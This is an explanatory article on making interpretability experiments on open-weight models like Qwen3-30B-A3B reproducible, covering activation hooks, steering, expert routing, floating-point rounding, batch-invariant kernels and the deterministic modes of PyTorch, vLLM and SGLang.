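# Deterministic inference settings and activation hooks for reproducible interpretability studies of open-weight models

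## Activations, hooks, greedy decoding and expert routing

Interpretability research on language models studies what happens inside a model between input and output. Researchers record activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. They search these activations for patterns and change them to see whether the output changes. This requires access to the model itself, which is why much of the field works on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

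People who run an open-weight model with the same parameters often get different numbers. Even on repeated runs, the same prompt can give slightly different activations and sometimes different text, depending on random draws, the software, the graphics card and the other prompts the machine was processing at the time. Researchers have several ways to control this, which serve different purposes: decoding at temperature zero, deterministic server modes, logs of seeds and software versions, and hooks, which are pieces of code that record or change activations during a run.

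Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, is a convenient example. It has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for any one token, according to the *Qwen3MoE* page in the documentation for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models.

### From text to logits

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. An embedding table turns each token number into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and 48 layers then process these vectors in turn. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, gives a compact account of the last steps. The model rescales the final vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them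 into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

To generate text, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It normally picks at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest logits. If only two tokens are in contention, with logits 14.2 and 14.1, the software picks the higher one about 52% of the time at temperature 1 and about 73% of the time at temperature 0.1. Division by zero is impossible, so software treats temperature zero as a special case and always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

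Greedy decoding removes only the randomness of sampling, so answers can still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this variation to rounding, which changes with the number of requests a server processes together. If the top two logits are close and rounding swaps their order, greedy decoding picks a different token, and the model then continues from a different text.

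### The residual stream

Between the embedding and the logits, each token has one running vector that the layers update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described it as a communication channel between layers and used the name residual stream. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network then processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the stream instead of replacing it:

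h(next) = h + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward network gets its input after attention has added its output to the stream, so the order of the two matters. By the end of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stream is the original embedding plus 96 outputs, two from each of 48 layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This also applies to numerical discrepancies, so a small difference in layer 3 is part of the input to all 45 layers above it.

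Whether the formula holds exactly depends on where the model normalises. In most current models, including Qwen3, attention and the feed-forward network each normalise their own copy of the input, so the stream remains a plain sum. In the older arrangement, which Li writes out, the model normalises the sum itself, and the formula does not hold exactly. Anyone comparing activations from two codebases has to know whether each one records them before or after normalisation.

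### What a hook does

A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a point in the model and that runs every time the computation reaches that point. Most open models run in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. PyTorch's reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* describes one kind of hook, which the library calls after a component has computed its output. The library passes the hook the component, its input and its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output in the rest of the computation; otherwise the output is unchanged. Registering a hook also returns a handle that the researcher can use to remove it later.

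Those two return values correspond to the two uses of hooks, reading and intervening. To read an activation, the hook copies it to memory and returns nothing. The main difficulty is the volume of data: the residual stream of Qwen3-30B-A3B after each of its 48 layers contains 98,304 numbers per token, or about 0.2 megabytes in a 16-bit format, so a 1,000-token response takes up about 200 megabytes. Researchers therefore save only some of the activations. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study that predicts tool-calling errors from activations, saved them only for the final token and only at every fifth layer.

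To intervene, the hook returns an altered activation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, altered activations by setting them to zero, scaling them, adding noise to them, or replacing them with activations from a reference run. The hooks are temporary, so the weights stay unchanged. The study compared each intervention with an unmodified baseline and a sham, and recorded the seed when adding random noise.

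Steering is a popular intervention that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used it to ask whether reasoning models settle on calling an external tool before they begin to reason. They collected the activations just before the first reasoning token, averaged them separately over the cases where the model went on to call a tool and the cases where it did not, and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector v. A hook then replaced h with

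h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. On one benchmark, with Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, α = 4 turned 16% of the no-tool cases into tool calls, α = 8 turned 38%, and α = 12 turned 62%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, which is good evidence that the direction mattered and not just the disturbance.

Reproducing this requires knowing the formula, the layer, the token position, α, and whether the hook stayed active during generation (it did). The value of α does not carry over from one model to another. One combination of model and benchmark required raising α to 30 because the activations there were much larger.

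### How a token gets its experts

Esakkiraja and colleagues left OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because its mixture-of-experts design required a different steering technique. In a mixture-of-experts model, a set of smaller networks, called experts, replaces the feed-forward network, and only a few of them process each token. Attention and the residual stream stay the same. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token.

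*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the form that Qwen3 uses. Let x be the vector that enters the expert layer for one token.

1. s = xW. The router is a matrix W with one column per expert. Multiplying x by it gives the routing logits s, one score per expert.
2. The K experts with the highest scores stay in and the others drop out. The boundary between them is the top-K cutoff.
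3. gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the K chosen experts only. These weights add up to one.
4. y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x). The output y is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has four experts, K = 2, and routing logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. The router selects experts 1 and 2. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer outputs (0.73, 0.54). Expert 3 does not run, because its logit is 0.1 below expert 2's. If its output would have been (0, −2), a change in x just large enough to lift its logit above expert 2's would make the layer's output jump to roughly (0.73, −0.54). Because of this jump, which an ordinary feed-forward network does not have, a rounding difference can cause a large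 change in the output when two experts nearly tie at the cutoff.

Li describes the same procedure in another order, taking the softmax over all the experts first, which gives 0.57, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.03 in the toy example. The router then keeps the two largest and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 again. In Transformers, the rescaling is a configuration setting that Hugging Face lists as off by default. Leaving it off would keep the toy weights at 0.57 and 0.21 and shrink the output by more than a fifth. The listed defaults also include 24 layers, while the real model has 48. A replication should load the configuration file that comes with the weights and not rely on defaults.

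A hook can read or change routing logits, as it can any other activation. Hugging Face describes the routing logits that its software returns as both "raw" and "post-softmax" in the same line, which is contradictory. If the 128 values for a token add up to one, they are probabilities rather than logits.

### Prefill, decode and batches

An inference engine is software that runs a model efficiently for many requests. vLLM and SGLang are the two that come up most often with open-weight models. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* separates the engine's work into prefill and decode. In prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt in one pass and picks the first new token. In decode, it needs to process only the newest token to produce the next one, because it has cached the attention keys and values for all earlier tokens.

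An engine also processes requests in batches. At each step, vLLM joins the tokens of all active requests into one long sequence and masks attention so that no request can access another's tokens. It may combine the prefill of some requests with the decode of others. The other requests in a batch would not affect a request's result in exact arithmetic, but they can when values are rounded.

If a hook changes the activations at a prompt token during prefill, the altered data stay in the key-value cache and keep influencing later tokens after the researcher removes the hook. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* therefore treats hook duration as a separate experimental condition, comparing hooks that stay on through the model's answer with hooks that are removed when the question begins.

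### Generating text first and collecting activations afterwards

Fast inference engines make activations hard to access. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* found that vLLM exposed only the last layer's activations, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis that estimates from activations whether generated code is correct, found that it exposed none. Both used a now-common two-step workflow. First, the researcher generates responses with vLLM and saves them. Then the researcher loads the same model into Transformers, runs it on the prompt and saved response as a single text, and collects the activations. Running a model on fixed text instead of letting it generate its own is called teacher forcing. It is fast even in slower software because it takes one pass over the whole text instead of one pass per token.

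The procedure is valid because attention in these models is causal, as Esakkiraja and colleagues note, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In exact arithmetic, the activations at token 50 of a finished text are therefore the same ones the model would have computed when token 50 was the newest.

Researchers also need to track which row of activations belongs to which token. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), which follows activations through a model's reasoning, specifies its indexing. With P prompt tokens and T generated tokens, the second pass returns P + T rows of activations, numbered from 0. The starting state is row P − 1, the last prompt token, and the state for generated token t is row P − 1 + t. For a prompt of five tokens and a response of three, the starting state is row 4 and the response occupies rows 5 to 7. The logits that produced the first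 generated token come from row 4, because row 5 holds the state after the model has processed that token. A researcher looking for what led to a token therefore needs the row before the token's own.

The second pass recomputes the activations, so if it differs from the first, the researcher is explaining the text with activations from a slightly different computation. Both passes must therefore use the same token numbers, which are safer to save than the text because tokenising text again can split it differently. They must also use the same chat template (the set of markers a model expects around each turn of a conversation) and the same weights in the same number format, and a mixture-of-experts model should use the same experts in both. For text from greedy decoding, a quick partial check is whether the highest logit at each position of the second pass belongs to the token that the first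 pass chose.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* compared the two programs and found small but significant differences in token probabilities. *DECK* (2026), a study of hallucination, ran identical tokens through Llama-3-8B-Instruct in both a compressed 4-bit format and a 16-bit format. The last-layer activations had a mean cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, and a probe (a simple classifier that makes predictions from activations) gave the same result on both. This is reassuring for probes on similar models, but it is weak evidence about Qwen3-30B-A3B, because Llama-3-8B has no expert routing that could change.

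*STONIC* (2026), a protocol for measuring the values that models express, avoids the problem by ruling out a second pass. It captures activations after every layer inside vLLM while the model generates, and keeps four summaries per response: the last prompt token, the first output token, the last output token, and the mean over the output. An engine normally stops once it has picked the last output token and never runs that token through the model, so *STONIC* generates one extra token and discards it. With a single pass, the researcher must decide in advance what to keep, whereas saved text can be run through the model again whenever a new question comes up.

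To see what a steered model writes, one has to steer it during generation. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in from IBM, adds hooks to vLLM for both reading activations (passive programming) and intervening on them (active programming).

### Three grades of reproducibility

People who say that a result "reproduces" can mean quite different things, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

- Bitwise identical numbers: every stored bit of the activations or logits is equal between two runs. A value of 1.0000001 in place of 1.0 is a failure.
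- Identical tokens: both runs produce the same sequence of tokens. The numbers underneath may differ, provided that the same token has the highest logit at every step of greedy decoding.
- The same scientific finding: the conclusion holds in both runs. The probe still beats chance, or the steering vector still flips decisions, though individual responses may differ.

Under greedy decoding, bitwise identical logits guarantee identical tokens, but the same tokens can come from different logits. In the *DECK* comparison, for example, the tokens were the same by construction but the activations differed, and the finding still held.

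A finding can also hold when the tokens are no longer identical. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran a tuned model of 1.7 billion parameters on two different graphics cards, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Both runs used identical requests and an identical batch-invariant server, so other requests in the batch could not affect a result. The tokens differed in 58.2% and 57.6% of cases in the two main sets of calls. Yet all 9 of the main comparisons that were rerun gave the same verdict, and no configuration's accuracy changed by more than 0.010. The evidence comes from one small model, and the study did not rerun the other 10 of its 19 main comparisons.

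The grade a study needs depends on its claim. An average over thousands of prompts can stay nearly the same when many tokens change, but an analysis of how a model processes one particular sentence needs at least identical tokens. Bitwise identity is most useful for debugging. If two runs without a hook agree exactly, and adding a hook that should only read activations changes even one bit of the logits, the hook caused the difference. If the two runs without the hook don't agree exactly, the difference could be noise.

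The third grade is the hardest to check, because someone has to state what the finding was. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used small open models to repeat an experiment on whether language models plan their rhymes ahead. It reproduced the shape of the original's main curve but not the mechanism the original proposed, and commented that "getting the curve is not the same as getting the circuit". The original had not published its steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replication had to reverse-engineer them.

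## One prompt run 1,000 times at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a larger relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each response was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which include the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the variety arose later, when the other 992 split into at least 72 texts.

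When the lab repeated the test with GPU code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. That is strong evidence that the variation came from the order of additions.

### Addition depends on the order

A computer stores a floating-point number as a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent, and it rounds every result to fit. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a format that keeps three decimal digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, has too many digits. Now suppose that a program has to add 23.4 twice:

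- Left to right: 1230 + 23.4 = 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. Then 1250 + 23.4 = 1273.4, which rounds to 1270.
- Small numbers first: 23.4 + 23.4 = 46.8. Then 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8, which rounds to 1280.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, and the most common one, BF16, keeps between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves the total at 1.0, because each is less than half a step. The 32-bit format FP32 has much finer steps, and both orders give the same answer in this example.

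### How the batch size changes the order

A kernel is a GPU program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. When Qwen3-30B-A3B multiplies a token's vector of 2,048 numbers by a matrix, each output number is a sum of 2,048 products, which the kernel has to add in some order.

Kernels normally divide the output into tiles and give each tile to one core, which computes its sums from start to finish. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers in tiles of 128 by 128 has 64 tiles, so it can occupy only 64 cores. *LLM-42* (2026), a study of deterministic inference by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, used an H100 GPU, which has 114 such cores, so 50 would be idle. To use them, a kernel can split each sum between several cores and add the partial sums at the end, which is faster but changes the order of the additions. In the three-digit example, one core working from left to right gets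 1270, while two cores, one holding 1230 and the other holding both 23.4s, get 1280.

Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on the number of input rows, one for each token the engine is processing at that step. During decoding, each request contributes one row, so the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

Thinking Machines Lab showed in a few lines of PyTorch that the shape of the input can change the result of a matrix multiplication. The lab multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix and kept the first row of the result, then multiplied the first row alone by the same second matrix. The two results would be equal in exact arithmetic, but they differed by as much as 1,669.25. The example is a stress test, since the inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000 and produce terms of up to a million that mostly cancel. Each calculation gave the same answer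 every time the lab repeated it, so the difference was not due to chance.

Attention results can also depend on how tokens are split between cached and new. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached tokens separately from new ones. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If the same 128 tokens arrive together, it needs four, so the sums differ even though the text is the same and no other request is present. This affects anyone who generates text first and collects activations afterwards, because only generation reads from a cache.

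Gond and colleagues examined the standard kernels and found that results from NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library and the usual normalisation kernels depend on batch size. Results from the FlashAttention-3 kernel do not, as long as it doesn't split its sums. They also point out that, at a fixed batch size, a row's result does not depend on its position in the batch. Other requests affect the result through how much they add to the batch, not through their content.

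The last step is server load, because the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. If the same requests arrived at the same moments, the server would produce the same results again. But users control only their own requests, so the load is effectively random to them. The batch size can change many times over 1,000 tokens, so each of the 1,000 Feynman requests could go through a different series of batch sizes.

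### The thread-timing explanation and the test against it

An older explanation also involves the same rounding errors but attributes the differences between runs to thread timing. A GPU runs many threads at once, and if each adds its contribution to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. Yuan and colleagues describe the order of each sum as "determined by thread scheduling". Under this explanation, two runs could differ even with identical inputs and an identical batch.

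An atomic add is a hardware instruction that lets many cores add to the same number. It guarantees that every contribution counts, but not the order of the additions. If 100 cores each use it to add one element of a list to a total, the total can vary from run to run.

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether thread timing changes the results of matrix multiplication. The lab multiplied the same two random 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in BF16 on a GPU 1,000 times and compared each result with the first. All of them matched bit for bit. The multiplication involves many parallel threads and a lot of rounding, so some results should have differed if thread timing set the order of addition.

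The test covers only one of the operations a model uses. For the others, the lab argues that the forward pass, the computation from input to logits, normally contains no atomic adds. Kernels can avoid them by giving each core a complete sum, or by splitting the numbers into groups, such as 100 numbers into five groups of 20, and adding the subtotals in a fixed order. Gond and colleagues also found no atomic adds in the forward pass.

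Two other studies also found that repeated runs gave identical output. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each test sequence twice alone before batching it. The two solo runs chose the same token at every position in every valid experiment. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IsoMoE*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 56 maths problems with some experts on the GPU and others on the CPU. With the arrangement unchanged, both engines they tried reproduced all 56 responses after a restart.

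Thread timing still matters in training because the backward pass, which computes gradients, can use atomic adds in its attention kernel. Researchers who use gradients to trace which parts of a model influenced an output also run a backward pass, so they cannot assume that repeating a calculation gives identical numbers.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) still lists thread scheduling among the causes of the variation it reports. The experiment changed the batches that accompanied each prompt, so it does not test thread timing separately.

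### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

Most rounding differences don't change the output, because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. If no logit moves by more than ε, the chosen token can change only when its logit leads the second-highest by 2ε or less, since in the worst case the top logit falls by ε and the second rises by ε.

BF16 stores logits of 14.2 and 14.1 as 14.1875 and 14.125, which are adjacent values because BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If each moves one step toward the other, their order swaps. If only one does, they tie, and SGLang picks the token with the lower vocabulary ID. If the runner-up were at 12, the same shifts would not change the chosen token.

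Yuan and colleagues recorded a run in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, a lead of about 0.12 in the logits. In a run under a different configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

After a flip, the two runs are processing different texts, so later differences are normal responses to different inputs rather than rounding errors. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then ran them again with requests arriving at six per second. The paired responses typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and most pairs did not match again afterward, even for a short stretch.

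In the Feynman example the flip was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. A flip can matter more when a model is working on a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same programming task. The runs matched for 93 tokens and then took different approaches. Across that model's runs in the same setup, the median first difference came at token 32.

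### How far token probabilities move

The Feynman experiment recorded only text, so it could detect a change in the probabilities only when a token changed. Fu and colleagues measured the probabilities directly in January 2026. They used four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B) and four processors (NVIDIA's A100, A6000 and H200, and Huawei's Ascend-910). They ran each of ten test questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with other randomly chosen questions, 50 times per configuration. They stopped comparing at the first token where any run diverged, so every comparison was between runs on the same text.

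For about 90% of the ten most probable candidate tokens at each position, the probability varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs. For roughly 1%, it varied by as much as 5%. The large shifts occurred when a token's probability was roughly 0.2 to 0.8, while probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits, however, varied by similar amounts regardless of the token's probability.

The softmax function explains the difference. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is

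p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

where g is its lead in the logits. A small change Δg in the lead changes p by about p(1 − p)Δg. If Δg is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.1.

When a hook experiment measures how much an intervention changes a token's probability, background noise is greatest at positions where the model splits probability among several tokens, and those are often the interesting ones. Measuring logits instead spreads the noise more evenly but does not remove it.

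The pattern was almost the same on all four processors and in four sizes of Gemma3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Variation increased with batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, however, found that the typical disturbance to the lead changed by only 3% as they raised the batch size from 2 to 64, and that sizes 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics. The two studies measured different things, since Fu and colleagues compared batched runs with one another and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a batched run with a solo one. The identical statistics at three batch sizes suggest that the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three.

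### How often batching flips a token

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared batched BF16 runs with a reference run that used batch-invariant kernels, on maths problems (MATH500 and GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). Their timing runs used an A6000. The rates below are the percentage of decode steps at which batching changed the token, counting only positions up to and including the first difference.

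| Problem set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.67% | 0.47% | 1.16% | 0.36% | 0.48% |
| GSM8K | 0.86% | 0.61% | 1.02% | 0.45% | 0.32% |
| HumanEval | 1.27% | 0.84% | 1.09% | 0.59% | 0.51% |

They mostly filled the batches with copies of the same prompt. Flips still occurred, which supports the view that batch size matters and the content of the other requests does not. With mixed prompts, the flip rate for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 was 0.53%, compared with 0.48% with identical prompts.

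The 1,000 Feynman responses contained 102,000 tokens before the first split. By these rates, even at 0.3% per token, about 300 of those tokens should have flipped, but none did. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the likely reason is that flips are not spread evenly over a text. A prompt leads the model through a fixed series of positions until the first flip, and only some of those positions have two candidates close enough to swap. Results from one prompt are therefore weak evidence of how often flips occur in general.

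Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured this concentration. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in the 16-bit format FP16, with batch sizes of 1 and then 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 1,405 where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart.

The number format strongly affects how many flips occur. In a separate comparison on an NVIDIA L4, the same model had no flips in FP32, 45 in FP16 and 320 in BF16, again over 32,640 positions. The smallest possible change in the lead was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected for a format with three fewer binary digits of precision. The two FP16 counts, 62 and 45, show that the number of flips is not very stable.

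Near-ties may not explain every flip. Chu and colleagues recomputed only the tokens whose lead over the next most probable token was below a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.5 made 97.5% of responses match the reference, but matching all of them took a threshold of 4, at which the top token is about 55 times as probable as the next. For the DeepSeek model, it took a threshold of 16. About 10% of the replacement tokens in that model were not among the 50 most probable, which is hard to attribute to a small rounding difference.

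They also compared the keys and values that attention stores for each token, which are themselves activations, with the reference. Before the first token flip, the difference was small and did not grow along the text. At the flip, in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it jumped to about 41 times that level for keys and 44 times for values. For interpretability work, this means activations from two runs are nearly comparable up to the first different token and should not be compared position by position after it.

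A test at a single prompt length can make a setup look deterministic when it isn't. In the BF16 version of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no difference between solo and batched runs at a sequence length of 512 tokens, but at 256 tokens batching changed the lead at more than half the positions. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 produced differences and a batch of 32 did not. The runs matched in some cases because the kernels happened to add in the same order for those shapes.

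*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) provides the most direct check of the cause. Suzuki served Gemma 4 31B with vLLM on a single RTX PRO 6000 and sent 70 prompts five times each from eight concurrent senders, changing only whether the server used batch-invariant kernels. With them, all 350 outputs were identical. Without them, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, but the model's label for whether documents met a requirement changed on only 5. The variation in the Feynman result therefore also occurs with other prompts and another model.

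### The model in the experiment has experts

Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model, as Gu and colleagues note, so some of the differences among the 80 texts may have started with a swapped expert rather than a near-tie between two words. The experiment recorded only the text, so it can't show which. The five models that Chu and colleagues tested have no experts, and their outputs still flip, so expert routing isn't necessary for the effect, but it could make it larger.

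*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested whether mixture-of-experts models vary more. Verma ran one prompt at temperature zero in five settings: alone, in batches of 8, 32 or 128 identical prompts, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. At first, Qwen3-8B, which has no experts, gave two different texts, with the earliest difference at token 58. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has experts, gave four, with the earliest difference at token 13. The apparent effect of experts did not hold up over five repeats, in which Qwen3-8B gave one text and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two, the same as Qwen3-14B, which also has no experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, gave 3.8 on average.

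The outputs of the two mixture-of-experts models varied at least as much as those of the models without experts, but the models also differ in size and training, and Verma used only one prompt. Verma did not record which experts the models used, so it is unknown whether any of the extra texts began with a change of expert.

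## Deterministic modes in PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang

To get identical numbers from two runs, a researcher can either keep the batch the same in both or use batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result in any batch. The first is easy in a script that one person controls. A server's batches change with its traffic, so the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang rely on batch-invariant kernels.

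### One process in PyTorch

Suppose a researcher loads Qwen3-30B-A3B in Transformers, runs 100 prompts in batches of eight and records activations with hooks. No other user shares the process, so server load plays no part. Researchers commonly use these settings to make such a script repeatable:

- `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use a deterministic version of each operation where it has one and stop with an error where it has none. It mostly affects operations that use atomic adds, such as `scatter_add`, which adds values into chosen positions of an array.
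- `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` fixes the scratch memory available to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library. Without it, cuBLAS can return slightly different results when several streams of work run on one GPU at once.
- `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True` appears in many scripts but affects only convolutions, which Qwen3 does not use.
- `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` fixes the method by which several GPUs add up their partial results.

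LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a September 2025 post by the SGLang team, describes a training setup that uses all of these settings except the convolution one. It also replaces FlashAttention-3 with an older version that has a deterministic backward pass. Two training runs of Qwen3-8B then produced identical curves. Researchers who compute gradients need the same precautions, but the settings change little for a forward pass alone, because the usual kernels contain no atomic adds.

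None of these settings controls the batch shape. By PyTorch's definition, an algorithm is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input on the same software and hardware. The multiplication in Thinking Machines Lab's stress test is deterministic by this definition, because a whole matrix and its first row alone are different inputs.

The researcher has to fix the shape separately by using the same number of prompts per batch, the same padded length and the same split between cached and new tokens. It is easy to change the shape by accident, for example by rerunning one prompt from a batch of eight to check an odd activation. The batch size falls to one, and the activation may change. Padding the batch back to eight rows restores the shape for most operations. However, if the software runs each expert in a mixture-of-experts model on only its own tokens, the size of each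 expert's input depends on how every token in the batch is routed. The safest repeat therefore uses the same eight prompts in the same order.

*BlockLock* (2026), a method that keeps batches in one fixed shape, increased running time in PyTorch by 0.5% to 0.8% compared with ordinary padded batches.

### How batch-invariant kernels work

The kernels that made the 1,000 Feynman responses identical add up the numbers for each token in an order that does not depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, because these operations add up long lists of numbers. Operations that treat each number separately need no change.

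Normalisation is the simplest operation to make batch-invariant. Qwen3 uses RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its elements, so the kernel adds 2,048 squares per token. The standard kernel gives each token to one core. When there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel would split each sum between cores, but the batch-invariant kernel leaves the spare cores idle. This loses little time because small batches run quickly anyway.

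Matrix multiplication needs the same restriction and a fixed tile configuration. GPUs multiply matrices with special circuits that process a whole tile at a time, and the instructions for different tile sizes can add in different orders, so the lab compiled one configuration and used it for every shape. If the tile has 256 rows and the batch has only 32, seven-eighths of the work is wasted. The lab's kernel was about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues measured a larger gap on an H100, with a peak of 194 trillion operations per second against 527 trillion for cuBLAS.

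Attention is the hardest operation to make deterministic because the engine can divide one text in many ways. One way is to split it into cached and new tokens, as in the earlier example of 80 and 48. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention runs fixes this, because the kernel then always receives one continuous list for all 128 tokens.

The other difficulty comes from long texts. In decode, the kernel has to compare each new token with every cached one. To do this faster, some kernels split the cached tokens among several cores, a technique called split-KV. With 1,000 cached tokens and four splits, each core takes 250.

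Fixing the size of the splits keeps their boundaries in place, whereas always using four splits makes the boundaries move with the length of the text. If the engine processes the same 1,000 tokens as the first half of a 2,000-token prompt, each of the four splits holds 500 tokens, so the sum for token 1,000 consists of two groups of 500 instead of four groups of 250. With a fixed size of 256, the groups for token 1,000 are 256, 256, 256 and 232, regardless of what follows.

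Engines that process long prompts in chunks must also cut them at the split boundaries. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts, a chunk limit of 8,192 tokens and a split size of 2,048. SGLang would normally fill the first chunk with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second split. In deterministic mode, SGLang takes only the first 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

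Using a single split also works, since there are no boundaries to move. Both engines do this with FlashAttention-3, but a single split makes long texts slower because one core has to do each sum.

### What determinism costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens each on Qwen3-8B with one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a deterministic version with an improved attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than standard vLLM.

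The first version of SGLang's deterministic mode slowed inference by 34.35% on average. LMSYS measured this on Qwen3-8B with two attention kernels and three workloads of 256 requests each, and the slowdowns ranged from 24.4% to 46.0%. A third kernel, written in the GPU language Triton, was 45% to 55% slower than its normal version.

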